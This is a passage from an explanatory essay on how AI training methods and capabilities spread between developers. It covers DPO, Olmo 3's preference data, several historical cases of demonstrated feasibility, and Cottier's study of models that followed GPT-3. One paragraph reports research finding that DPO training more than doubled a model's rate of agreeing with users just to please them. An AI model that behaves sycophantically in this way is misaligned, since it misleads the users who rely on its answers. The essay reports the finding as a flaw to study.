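π_ref is the starting model. The best model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its score, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can be turned round to give the score:

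r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both contain the same Z(x), and it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

This loss is the one from InstructGPT's second step, with the reward model's score replaced by a quantity computed from the language model's own probabilities. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer four times as likely and the rejected answer half as likely, the logarithms of the ratios are 1.39 and −0.69. Their difference times β is 0.21, and the loss falls to 0.59. A developer can train on a fixed file of comparisons using little more than the supervised step requires.

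Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on OpenAI's public summarisation comparisons and on 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, with each method at its best setting. People who compared the two directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. For dialogue, the team tried a public model that others had trained with PPO on Anthropic's data, and found no prompt or setting that made it better than an untuned base model. That may reflect one badly trained model, but it is consistent with the difficulty Huang and colleagues had.

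The tests used models of at most 6 billion parameters, so they could not show that DPO would match PPO at the frontier. They did show what a university group could achieve with published work. The group took its objective from OpenAI and its comparisons from OpenAI and Anthropic, and its improvement was available to everyone, including both companies.

*Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's open post-training recipe, compares DPO with PPO and settles on DPO for learning from preferences. Ai2 also used DPO in its OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models.

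### Open recipes in 2025 and 2026

The fullest public record of preference training now comes from Ai2. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final weights. The preference data, a kind that OpenAI withheld in 2022, consists of 200,000 pairs for the reasoning model and about 260,000 for the version that answers directly.

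But the pairs contain almost no human judgement. For the reasoning model, the preferred answer in each pair comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected one from a Qwen3 with 0.6 billion. Nobody compares the two, because the larger model's answer is usually better. Training Olmo on the preferred answers alone had made it worse, because it had little left to learn by imitation, but training it on the contrast between good and bad answers still improved it. For the direct-answer version, Ai2 added pairs for which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the winner and loser. Followers have replaced the labellers they could not afford with other developers' models, so they depend on access to those models.

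DPO raised the larger direct-answer model's score from 74.4% to 86.6% on a standard mathematics test and from 42.2% to 69.7% on a test of chat quality, but its safety score fell from 92.1% to 88.9%. Post-training as a whole took about 9 of the project's 56 days, because Ai2 ran each stage several times with different settings. Ai2 could draw on years of public recipes, but it still had to search for settings that suited its own model.

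Olmo 3 is less informative about frontier practice. Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent open reasoning models, though not SmolLM3, skip preference training and go from worked examples to reinforcement learning on answers a program can check. Ai2's recipe cannot show how OpenAI and Anthropic now combine human and machine judgements.

Outside researchers have used the release heavily. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses Ai2's supervised and DPO stages to study a different topic, and *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) uses the Olmo 3 preference pairs to study how DPO's settings should change with model size. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares public preference datasets by training OLMo 2 on each. A mixture selected from several of them beat each original dataset on average, so followers are now improving the data as well as the method.

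Other researchers have used Olmo 3's published training recipe to find faults in it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the smaller Olmo 3 model agreed with users just to please them. The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage, and pairs built from a large and a small Qwen model raised it more than pairs judged by GPT-4.1. A developer that copies the recipe will probably reproduce this flaw.

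Preferences can also pass from the judge to the model being trained. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) asked models to recommend products. In Tülu 3, where GPT-4o had judged the preference data, DPO moved the model's choices towards GPT-4o's favourite brands by 8 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2 to 14. The paper had to query a later release of GPT-4o than the one that judged the data, so the match is approximate. Its search of the public preference data for requests of this kind found almost no brands.

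## What is it worth to know that something can be done?

The followers in the last two sections had formulas, settings and accounts of failed experiments to work from. When a leader reveals only a result, followers learn only that it can be achieved. Even that can lead a company to start a project it had rejected, and to keep going when its first attempts fail.

### A project that was not worth starting

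Suppose a company is considering a project that costs 20 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. The company puts the chance of success at 10%, so the expected return is 10, less than the cost, and it does not start. Then a rival announces that it has succeeded at the same project. The company raises its estimate to 60%, and its expected profit is now 40.

Such a large jump is reasonable if the original 10% combined two doubts. The company may have thought there was a one-in-six chance that the goal was achievable at all, and a 60% chance that its own team would succeed if it was, which multiply to 10%. The rival's success removes only the first doubt, so the estimate rises to 60%.

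The project breaks even at a 20% chance of success. A company that already put its chances at 40% would have started without the news, and one whose estimate rose from 1% to 15% would still stay out. The prize usually shrinks too, because the rival is already selling to customers. A company that now puts its chances at 60% should go ahead as long as coming second is worth more than about 33.

The news also helps after work begins. Say there are ten plausible methods, of which at most one works, and the company has tried five without success. Without the rival's example, it should lower its estimate of the chance that the goal is achievable from one in six to one in eleven, and its managers may well cancel the project. If it has the example, it knows that one of the remaining five methods works, and the chance that the next one succeeds has risen from 10% to 20%.

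But the company still doesn't know which of the ten methods works, so its chances depend on how many it can afford to try. If 20 pays for six simultaneous trials, the chance that one of them uses the right method is 60%. If the company is less efficient and 20 pays for only two, the chance is 20% and the project breaks even on average. If the more efficient company also learned which method worked, it could run a single trial for about 3.3 and make a profit of nearly 97, provided the method worked as well for it as for the rival. In this example, the news of success is worth 40 to the more efficient company, and learning the method is worth up to 57 more.

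### Risky information without the details

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the same effect from the point of view of someone who wants to prevent it. His *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues ways that true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. The most familiar is a data hazard, in which specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.

An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without specifics, because a capable person can work them out. Bostrom noted that showing something is possible can be enough to create this hazard, and gave the nuclear bomb as an example. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. An attacker has countless options, most of them poor, so defenders who keep publicly worrying about one of them show the attacker where to look. Publicity about GPT-3 may have similarly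 steered other developers toward its method, which OpenAI had already published.

Estimating how much it helps to know only that something is possible requires looking at cases where followers knew of a success before they knew the method, because Bostrom's categories do not measure the size of this effect.

### How much RoseTTAFold's makers knew

The closest case in AI is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind entered it in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years, and won by a wide margin. At the contest's conference, DeepMind described five features of the design:

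- The network read the sequences of related proteins directly, where earlier programs had used statistics computed from them.
- It used attention, the mechanism at the centre of the Transformer, to relate parts of the protein that are far apart along the chain.
- Two tracks, one for the sequence and one for a map of distances within the protein, passed information back and forth.
- A further network adjusted the positions of the atoms directly. Its design ensured that rotating the input simply rotated the output.
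- DeepMind trained all the parts together, using errors in the final shape to correct every parameter.

A group at the University of Washington, which had come second in the contest, began working from this outline. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) describe testing different combinations of the five features. They did not know how DeepMind had connected the parts, so they tried many ways of passing information between them. Their first success was a two-track network that did considerably better than their contest entry.

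They then added a third track, which worked on the protein's three-dimensional shape and exchanged information with the other two throughout. By their account, AlphaFold 2 began work on the shape only after the other two tracks had finished. RoseTTAFold, the program they had built within seven months, was therefore a new design that used DeepMind's ideas.

On one common measure of accuracy, AlphaFold 2 scored about 90 out of 100 on the contest's proteins and RoseTTAFold about 80. RoseTTAFold clearly outperformed the other leading entries, and its predictions were good enough to help researchers work out four protein structures from X-ray data after earlier attempts had failed.

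The team had much less hardware than DeepMind. Its graphics chips had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so the team used pieces totalling 260 amino acids. Baek and colleagues thought this limit on the size of their models might partly explain the gap in accuracy, along with differences in design and in the computation used for each prediction. DeepMind had reported using several graphics chips for days on a single protein. For proteins of up to 400 amino acids, RoseTTAFold needed about an hour and a half to search for related proteins and then about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. A more accurate version took five minutes on the card and another hour on 15 ordinary processor cores.

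DeepMind's result also gave the team a target, because AlphaFold 2's scores on the same proteins showed how much room for improvement remained. Without those scores, a two-track network that beat everything else available might have seemed good enough.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the demonstration alone. DeepMind's result prompted the work, and Baek and colleagues wrote that it left open whether anyone outside a leading AI company could match it. But their first improvement came from features that DeepMind had described, and the group was already among the best in the world at the problem. A group that had heard only the score would have had to search much longer.

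### Was the bomb's main secret that it worked?

People sometimes say that the main secret of the atomic bomb was that it worked. If so, the United States revealed it at Hiroshima, and other countries then needed only money and uranium or plutonium to build their own.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that much of what a bomb-maker needs exists only as tacit knowledge. The chapter MacKenzie wrote with Spinardi in *Knowing Machines* gives a fuller history, which supports part of the popular claim and undermines the rest.

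The news did persuade governments to start serious bomb programmes. Until 1945, the German and Soviet governments doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify American levels of spending. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top-priority programme, partly because it now knew a bomb could work and partly because it felt threatened. In France, many had thought a bomb too ambitious for any country but a superpower. Britain's successful test in 1952 weakened that belief, and the French government committed itself to building a bomb two years later, even though Britain was no threat to France.

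The American success also narrowed the search for other countries. The United States had pursued two materials, uranium and plutonium, and two ways of detonating them. Other countries knew that both materials had worked, so they could safely concentrate on one. The Soviet Union put plutonium first and did not have to develop uranium separation as quickly.

Yet the followers took no less time to build a bomb once they had started, as these approximate dates from MacKenzie show.

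| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb test | Further years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 1967 | 3 |

The Soviet team had far more to work from than the news that an atomic bomb had worked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, had supplied a detailed description and diagram of the American plutonium bomb, and the team decided to copy it. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, later recalled that Soviet scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The hardest problems were in engineering, such as casting large blocks of explosive without flaws and making the charges go off at the same instant.

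More than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium. They never found a way to stop the explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. In 1944 British planners had expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all atomic research. By 1952 the British programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

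The Americans had made the same mistake, badly misjudging the engineering even though their experts understood the physics. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000.

Development times are rough evidence, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged. Every country in the table had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, which took far more people and money than designing the weapon, and most had fewer resources than the United States. The hydrogen bomb fits the popular claim better. Early doubts about whether it could work had slowed the Americans, and three of the four followers moved from atomic to hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had. But designers told MacKenzie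 and Spinardi that written knowledge is more useful for the part of the weapon that this step adds, so confidence may not fully explain the followers' speed.

A design on paper is much easier to produce than a working bomb. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons designed a bomb using only unclassified material (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*). They did not have to cast explosives or machine plutonium, the steps where the Soviet and British teams had struggled.

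MacKenzie compares the effect of a demonstration to seeing an older sibling ride a bicycle. Watching does not teach a child to ride, but it makes the child less likely to conclude from early falls that riding is impossible. In terms of the decision example, the bomb's success moved governments from 10% to 60%. This mainly affected when they started, and they still had to search among the ten methods.

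### Lasers that would not lase

Bombs are unusually difficult to build, and most of their details are secret. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins found a similar problem in the spread of the TEA laser, even though it was cheap, fairly simple and openly described. The TEA laser is a gas laser that runs at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Other laboratories had managed only about half that pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working early in 1968, although others had said the principle could not work. It kept the laser secret for two years and announced it in January 1970.

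Most British researchers learned of the laser from a short item in *New Scientist*. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. An experienced builder could make the simplest version in a few days with £500 to £2,000 of equipment. But several researchers had tried to build one from written sources alone, and nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded that way. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on somebody from one.

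Some of the omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "always enough to show that you've done it", but never enough to let others do it. Researchers wrote the early articles mainly to claim credit, so they established feasibility but revealed little of the method.

But openness would not have solved the problem, because the inventors did not fully understand their own machine. Collins later explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* that one obstacle was the wire between a heavy capacitor and the upper electrode. Anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a laboratory with a working laser had seen the capacitor mounted on a frame close to the electrode, and copied that without needing to know why it mattered.

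Written instructions could also make the task look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes, which gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A British group tried to follow the equations and gave up. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

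Collins studied only a few laboratories, and he acknowledged that someone might reinvent the laser without reading anything. At least two groups, one British and one French, had been no more than six months behind the Canadians on a more advanced version. By contrast, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes Russian measurements of sapphire that Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat, partly because they lacked the necessary tacit knowledge. Trust between scientists also mattered, since a claimed success is useful as a demonstration only if others believe it.

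Software avoids some of these difficulties because a training program can be copied exactly, unlike an explosive casting. But a paper on RLHF, like a circuit diagram, leaves out details needed to build a working version, as Huang and colleagues found when they reproduced OpenAI's summarisation results.

### What happened with the four-minute mile

Epoch AI uses the phrase "four minute mile" effects for cases where one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that they can do the same. One of its examples is the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1. The phrase comes from a popular story that nobody believed a person could run a mile in under four minutes until Roger Bannister did it in May 1954, and that others quickly followed because they now knew it was possible.

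The history does not support this. Two Swedish runners, Gunder Hägg and Arne Andersson, had lowered the mile record to 4 minutes 1.4 seconds by 1945. Progress then stalled for about a decade, largely because the Second World War had disrupted athletics, and records at other distances show much the same gap. By 1954 several runners were close to four minutes. Bannister made his attempt when he did partly because he expected the Australian John Landy to break four minutes that summer. Landy did so six weeks after Bannister. In his memoir, Bannister rejected the idea that informed people had thought it impossible.

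Landy did not need Bannister to show him that a mile could be run in under four minutes. Rivalry probably mattered more, and it affected Bannister as well as Landy. Four minutes was also an arbitrary line on a steady trend, and several people improving at similar rates will cross any such line at about the same time.

AI developers read the same papers, buy similar chips and compete for the same customers, so several may release similar models within months even if none of them learned anything from the first. The interval between two releases is therefore weak evidence of how much the second developer gained from knowing that the first had succeeded. A follower that changed its plans on hearing the news, as the French and Soviet governments did, would be better evidence. RoseTTAFold is an intermediate case, because its developers were already working on protein structure but reorganised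 their research around what DeepMind had shown.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

A joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published on 5 December is close to a pure case of demonstrated feasibility. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or describe their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings.

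A reader who hopes to find the same weaknesses still learns three useful things. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so the reader need not look for mistakes in particular programs. They do not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. AI models can find them, at least when used by two leading companies.

It is also informative that two companies found weaknesses separately. Suppose an outsider is unsure whether a company with such models has a 10% or a 60% chance of finding one. Two independent companies would both succeed 1% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second, so two successes would strongly favor the higher figure. The actual evidence is weaker because researchers at the two companies draw on the same literature and may have tried similar things.

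Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the exact timing of the discoveries. That makes sense, because how long a discovery took is a clue to how hard it was. A rival would plan differently if it knew the models had needed an afternoon rather than months.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described, in July, two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use. A week before the joint statement, the mathematical consultant John D. Cook had discussed rumours that laboratories were holding back results too dangerous to publish, and had given a reason to doubt them (*Cryptography in the Age of AI*, 2026). The December announcement confirmed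 the rumours and extended the known danger to cryptography in use.

The companies had a reason to accept the risk of encouraging attackers, because organisations will not replace their cryptography quickly unless they believe it is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. They could help defenders without revealing the method, because the remedy is the same whichever algorithm is weak.

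The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories. She supports careful disclosure of dangerous results but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

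The two separate discoveries fit her argument, and so does the nature of the result, because a mathematical attack can be complete on paper, while a country with the plans for a bomb still needs reactors, machinists and years of practice. For now, followers may be held back mainly because they lack a model that can find such an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to expect that to last, since their statement noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

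## How did other developers match GPT-3?

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave other developers a published method by describing the model's design and training settings. Within two months, early users were showing the public what the model could do. Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities is the most detailed account of what other developers did next, and covers nine models, including GPT-3.

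### How Cottier chose cases and estimated costs

In *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"* (2022), Cottier calls a model GPT-3-like if it predicts text, uses all its parameters for every token, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. He looked for such models by searching a public database, asking people in the field, and going through a list of Chinese models. Of the nine models he studied in detail, seven met the definition. The other two, PanGu-α (from Huawei and several Chinese partners) and GPT-NeoX-20B (from the independent research collective EleutherAI), looked like attempts that had fallen short.

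Developers seldom disclose what a training run cost, so Cottier estimated it. He divided the training compute by the speed the chips actually reached to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a price per chip-hour. To cover experiments and failed runs, he multiplied the result by about three, a figure based on intuition and one expert's opinion. He also consulted about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Many of his estimates are personal judgements. He gives each a range that he thinks is 90% likely to contain the truth, and the top of the range is often ten times the bottom.

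### Seven months to a better model, 23 to a copy

The table shows six of the models he looked at, with his estimates of when training finished.

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Made public | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | about October 2019 | May 2020 | |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | better |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | about June 2021 | August 2021 | similar |
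| PaLM | Google | about November 2021 | April 2022 | better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | February 2022 | worse |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | similar, later revised to worse |

DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that Gopher achieved record results on most of the 152 tasks DeepMind tried. Larger models improved most in areas such as reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less in logic and mathematics. Meta released its replication of GPT-3, OPT-175B, 23 months after the original.

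The first interval ends when DeepMind finished training and the second when Meta published, so the two are not comparable. Counting to publication in both cases gives about 18 months for Gopher and 23 for OPT-175B. DeepMind finished training about 14 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-3, and Meta about 27 months after.

The 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B also don't show how soon somebody could have copied GPT-3. Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models that came out before OPT-175B, but their developers all changed something, for example by making the model larger or training it in Chinese or Korean. A company able to copy GPT-3 usually had more to gain from beating it. Meta copied it because it wanted outside researchers to have a comparable model.

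### How close Meta came

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3's settings to follow, but their run still needed constant attention. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. When the loss shot up, the team returned to an earlier saved copy of the model, lowered the learning rate and carried on. They also tried a simpler optimiser mid-run, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Papers on large models generally leave out such troubles, but Meta published its logbook, which put some of this tacit knowledge in writing for later teams.

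OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard tasks when the prompt included no worked examples. It scored about 2% lower on average over the 14 tasks Cottier compared, which just met his threshold for a replication. Readers of the study then told him that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse, though some of them may have had later, improved versions of GPT-3 in mind. Cottier replied that he would probably no longer call it a successful replication. By that stricter standard, nobody had published a faithful copy of GPT-3 after two years.

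### What EleutherAI took from OpenAI's paper

EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3 and ended up with a 20-billion-parameter model, trained with about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) explain in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they could not practically test different settings at that size, so they relied on OpenAI's. They used the same batch size as the largest GPT-3 model and chose a learning rate between those OpenAI published for its 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models.

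Other developers also adopted one of OpenAI's choices without testing it at scale. OpenAI had repeated high-quality sources in GPT-3's training data, so EleutherAI did the same in its own dataset, the Pile. Black and colleagues saw no sign that this hurt their model. Zhang and colleagues trained OPT-175B on part of the Pile and found so many duplicates that they advised others to remove them before using the dataset.

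Cottier estimates in one part of his study that OpenAI's published settings saved EleutherAI two weeks, and in another that they saved a month, so these figures are rough. He also thinks that knowing all the settings saves 8% of the compute cost of replicating a model like GPT-3, with a range of 1% to 20%.

Stella Biderman told Cottier that, besides reading papers, the EleutherAI team had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The team's main shortage was chips. The cloud company CoreWeave provided computing free of charge in return for learning what hardware such training needs, and EleutherAI trained its model on 96 chips, compared with Meta's 992. Sid Black, the lead contributor, estimated a 40% to 50% chance that the team had the skill to replicate GPT-3 if given enough chips. Cottier suspected that this was too high, because a larger run would have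 brought problems the team had not yet met.

### Why the copy cost less

Rethink Priorities estimates that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost about seven times as much as the compute for OPT-175B's. The table gives the 90% ranges in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Whole project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
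| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the fall in cost came from better chips. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100, and Meta used its successor, the A100, which cost about the same to rent in 2022. The A100 has 2.5 times the peak speed and 2.5 times the memory, so Cottier judged it up to six times as efficient. This is an upper limit because extra memory saves money only indirectly, by letting the model fit on fewer chips, which then spend less time exchanging data.

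Cottier later pointed to Meta's more efficient use of its chips as another cause. Meta reported using 47% of their peak speed, compared with 21% for GPT-3. Multiplying this 2.2-fold gain by the 2.5-fold gain in peak speed gives 5.6, most of the sevenfold fall. However, companies may measure this share differently, and the gain probably reflects both better software and the A100's larger memory. Neither company benefited from DeepMind's later advice on model size, which would have cut the cost further.

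Cottier applied the same multiplier of about three to both Meta and OpenAI, so the whole-project figures cannot show whether Meta needed fewer experiments. Experiments are where a published method should save a follower the most, and the followers' own figures suggest that they experimented less. Zhang and colleagues estimated that tests and downtime roughly doubled the total for OPT-175B, which would put the project at about $3.4 million, just below Cottier's range. EleutherAI used only a third of its compute on preliminary work, although Biderman attributed this partly to luck and the team's experience with smaller models.

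### Publicity, chips and expertise

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that helped followers most, ahead of donated computing and free software. Little of this publicity came from the paper. OpenAI wrote it to avoid hype and didn't publish the usual blog post, and Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their later peak for six weeks. In July, early users posted examples of the model writing working code, and searches peaked within two weeks. These examples gave more people a reason to care about a method that had been public since May. However, search traffic mostly reflects the general public, and Cottier was very unsure whether the excitement influenced the leading developers.

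Donated computing mattered to groups that could not pay for it. Besides CoreWeave's help for EleutherAI, French research agencies gave about €3 million towards training BLOOM. The free software came largely from Nvidia rather than OpenAI, which had not released its own training software. AI21 Labs, EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all used Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which splits a large model across many chips. Nvidia sells the chips, so it gains when more companies train large models.

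Compute was the largest obstacle, followed by expertise. Rethink Priorities estimates that compute for a typical project cost 16 times as much as salaries (range 3 to 81) and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text (range 7 to 97). Every GPT-3-like model that Cottier knew of came from an AI company with more than $10 million or from a partnership with one.

Money could partly make up for inexperience. Cottier thinks four people with two years' combined experience of training large models could have replicated GPT-3 by 2022 with $10 million of compute, but that only the top three to seven labs could have done it with $2 million, because they use their chips more efficiently and waste fewer runs.

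### What Google and DeepMind were missing

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, the engineers and the data. Cottier concludes that they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 are very useful and improve predictably with size.

His evidence comes from a few insiders and is mixed. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that the company began scaling up language models soon after Irving arrived in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but perhaps not the inclination. She found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. The dates fit these accounts. DeepMind, which had already started, took seven months to pass GPT-3, and Google took about 18.

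Other developers could learn from GPT-3 that large language models are useful, and from OpenAI's scaling-law paper how predictably they improve. Anyone at Google could have read the paper in January 2020, four months before GPT-3 appeared. Google seems to have moved only after GPT-3, which suggests that the paper alone did not persuade it, although four months is a short time for a large company to change its plans.

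### How much time the papers saved

Cottier estimates that without the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, another developer would have taken about six months to find the scaling laws or build a model as capable as GPT-3. His 90% range is 1 to 18 months.

He began by asking how far GPT-3 was ahead of its time. The average growth of training compute implied that a run of that size should have come 25 months later. The upper edge of the same trend implied 2 months, and a remark by one researcher suggested 12. Cottier gave these weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

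0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

Cottier then cut his estimate from 11 months to six, because Turc had not been surprised by GPT-3 and because leading companies had taken a growing interest in such models since 2018. Both the weights and the final cut are judgement calls, and the three inputs differ by a factor of 12. Cottier also uses the six months to estimate how much GPT-3 sped up work at DeepMind and Google, which is a slightly different question. If the true figure were one month, the low end of his range, GPT-3 would be close to a case of multiple discovery.

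OpenAI and DeepMind both held their papers back. OpenAI probably published seven months after it finished training GPT-3, and DeepMind published twelve months after it finished Gopher. Allowing about three months to test a model and write it up, Rethink Priorities estimates delays of four months for GPT-3 and nine for Gopher. An OpenAI employee cited by Cottier said the company delayed the GPT-3 paper partly out of concern about the risks of advanced AI. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind withheld Gopher's weights and code to limit the spread of something potentially harmful, and Cottier assumes that the same concern delayed the paper. He thinks both delays slowed other developers significantly but does not estimate by how much.

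### Paper, product or rumour

The study is most convincing on how small and large followers differed. EleutherAI had to get chips, software and data, whereas Google already had all three and only lacked a reason to use them.

Cottier's evidence does not separate the effect of published methods from that of demonstrated feasibility. He acknowledges that he could not determine whether DeepMind and Google responded to inside information, the GPT-3 paper, or the publicity that followed. All three came within months of one another, so the dates do not show which one prompted the response.

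Cottier's findings are also limited because he could study only announced models, which leaves out private models and projects that never started. For example, former OpenAI staff who had helped build GPT-3 founded Anthropic in 2021, but none of the models he surveyed came from Anthropic. He may therefore have missed much of the knowledge that spread when people changed jobs.

In all nine cases the developers published their model's design and at least some of their training settings, which helps explain why compute was the main obstacle. Cottier was 70% confident that OpenAI, Google and DeepMind would publish less in future. OpenAI soon did so, releasing GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing even its size. Cottier's ranking of obstacles applies to developers who could read almost everything they needed, and he expected secrecy about methods to matter more if compute became cheaper while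 leading models stayed closed.

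## What have leading developers stopped publishing, and why?

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, described the model's size, design, training settings, data sources and hardware. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld almost all of this, and Google and Anthropic have become similarly guarded about their largest models. All three still publish test results and a good deal of safety research.

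### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 is a Transformer pretrained on public and licensed data and then trained with RLHF. The table compares these disclosures with those in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

| | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 report (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion parameters, plus seven smaller models | Withheld |
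| Design | Transformer with 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide | "Transformer-style" |
| Training settings | Batches of 3.2 million tokens, learning rate of 0.00006 | Withheld |
| Amount of text | 300 billion tokens | Withheld |
| Sources of text | Five datasets, with the share of each | Public and licensed data |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Training compute | About 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | Withheld |
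| Post-training | None | RLHF, without settings |

Followers such as EleutherAI and Meta had relied on much of the information in the GPT-3 column. The paper also explained how OpenAI had reduced 45 terabytes of compressed web pages to 570 gigabytes, by keeping pages that resembled high-quality texts and removing near-duplicates. It also gave the number of times each source was used in training. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but covered less than half of the filtered web text.

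The GPT-3 paper omitted some of the information needed to reproduce the model. OpenAI did not identify the books in its two book collections or release the weights and training code. Still, the InstructGPT paper described OpenAI's methods in detail a year before GPT-4. For GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed only that RLHF had made no difference to the average score on multiple-choice exams, which suggests that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining.

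OpenAI disclosed much more about what GPT-4 could do. It reported that the model scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. On MMLU, GPT-4 got 86.4% and GPT-3.5 got 70.0%.

OpenAI also reported that it had forecast GPT-4's performance, but didn't explain how to make such a forecast. It fitted a scaling law to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the law accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. DeepMind's forecast for Chinchilla had extrapolated across a less than 200-fold difference in compute. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

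The law for the loss was L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute. OpenAI did not print the three constants, and its chart showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. If u is that fraction and C₄ is GPT-4's compute, the formula becomes

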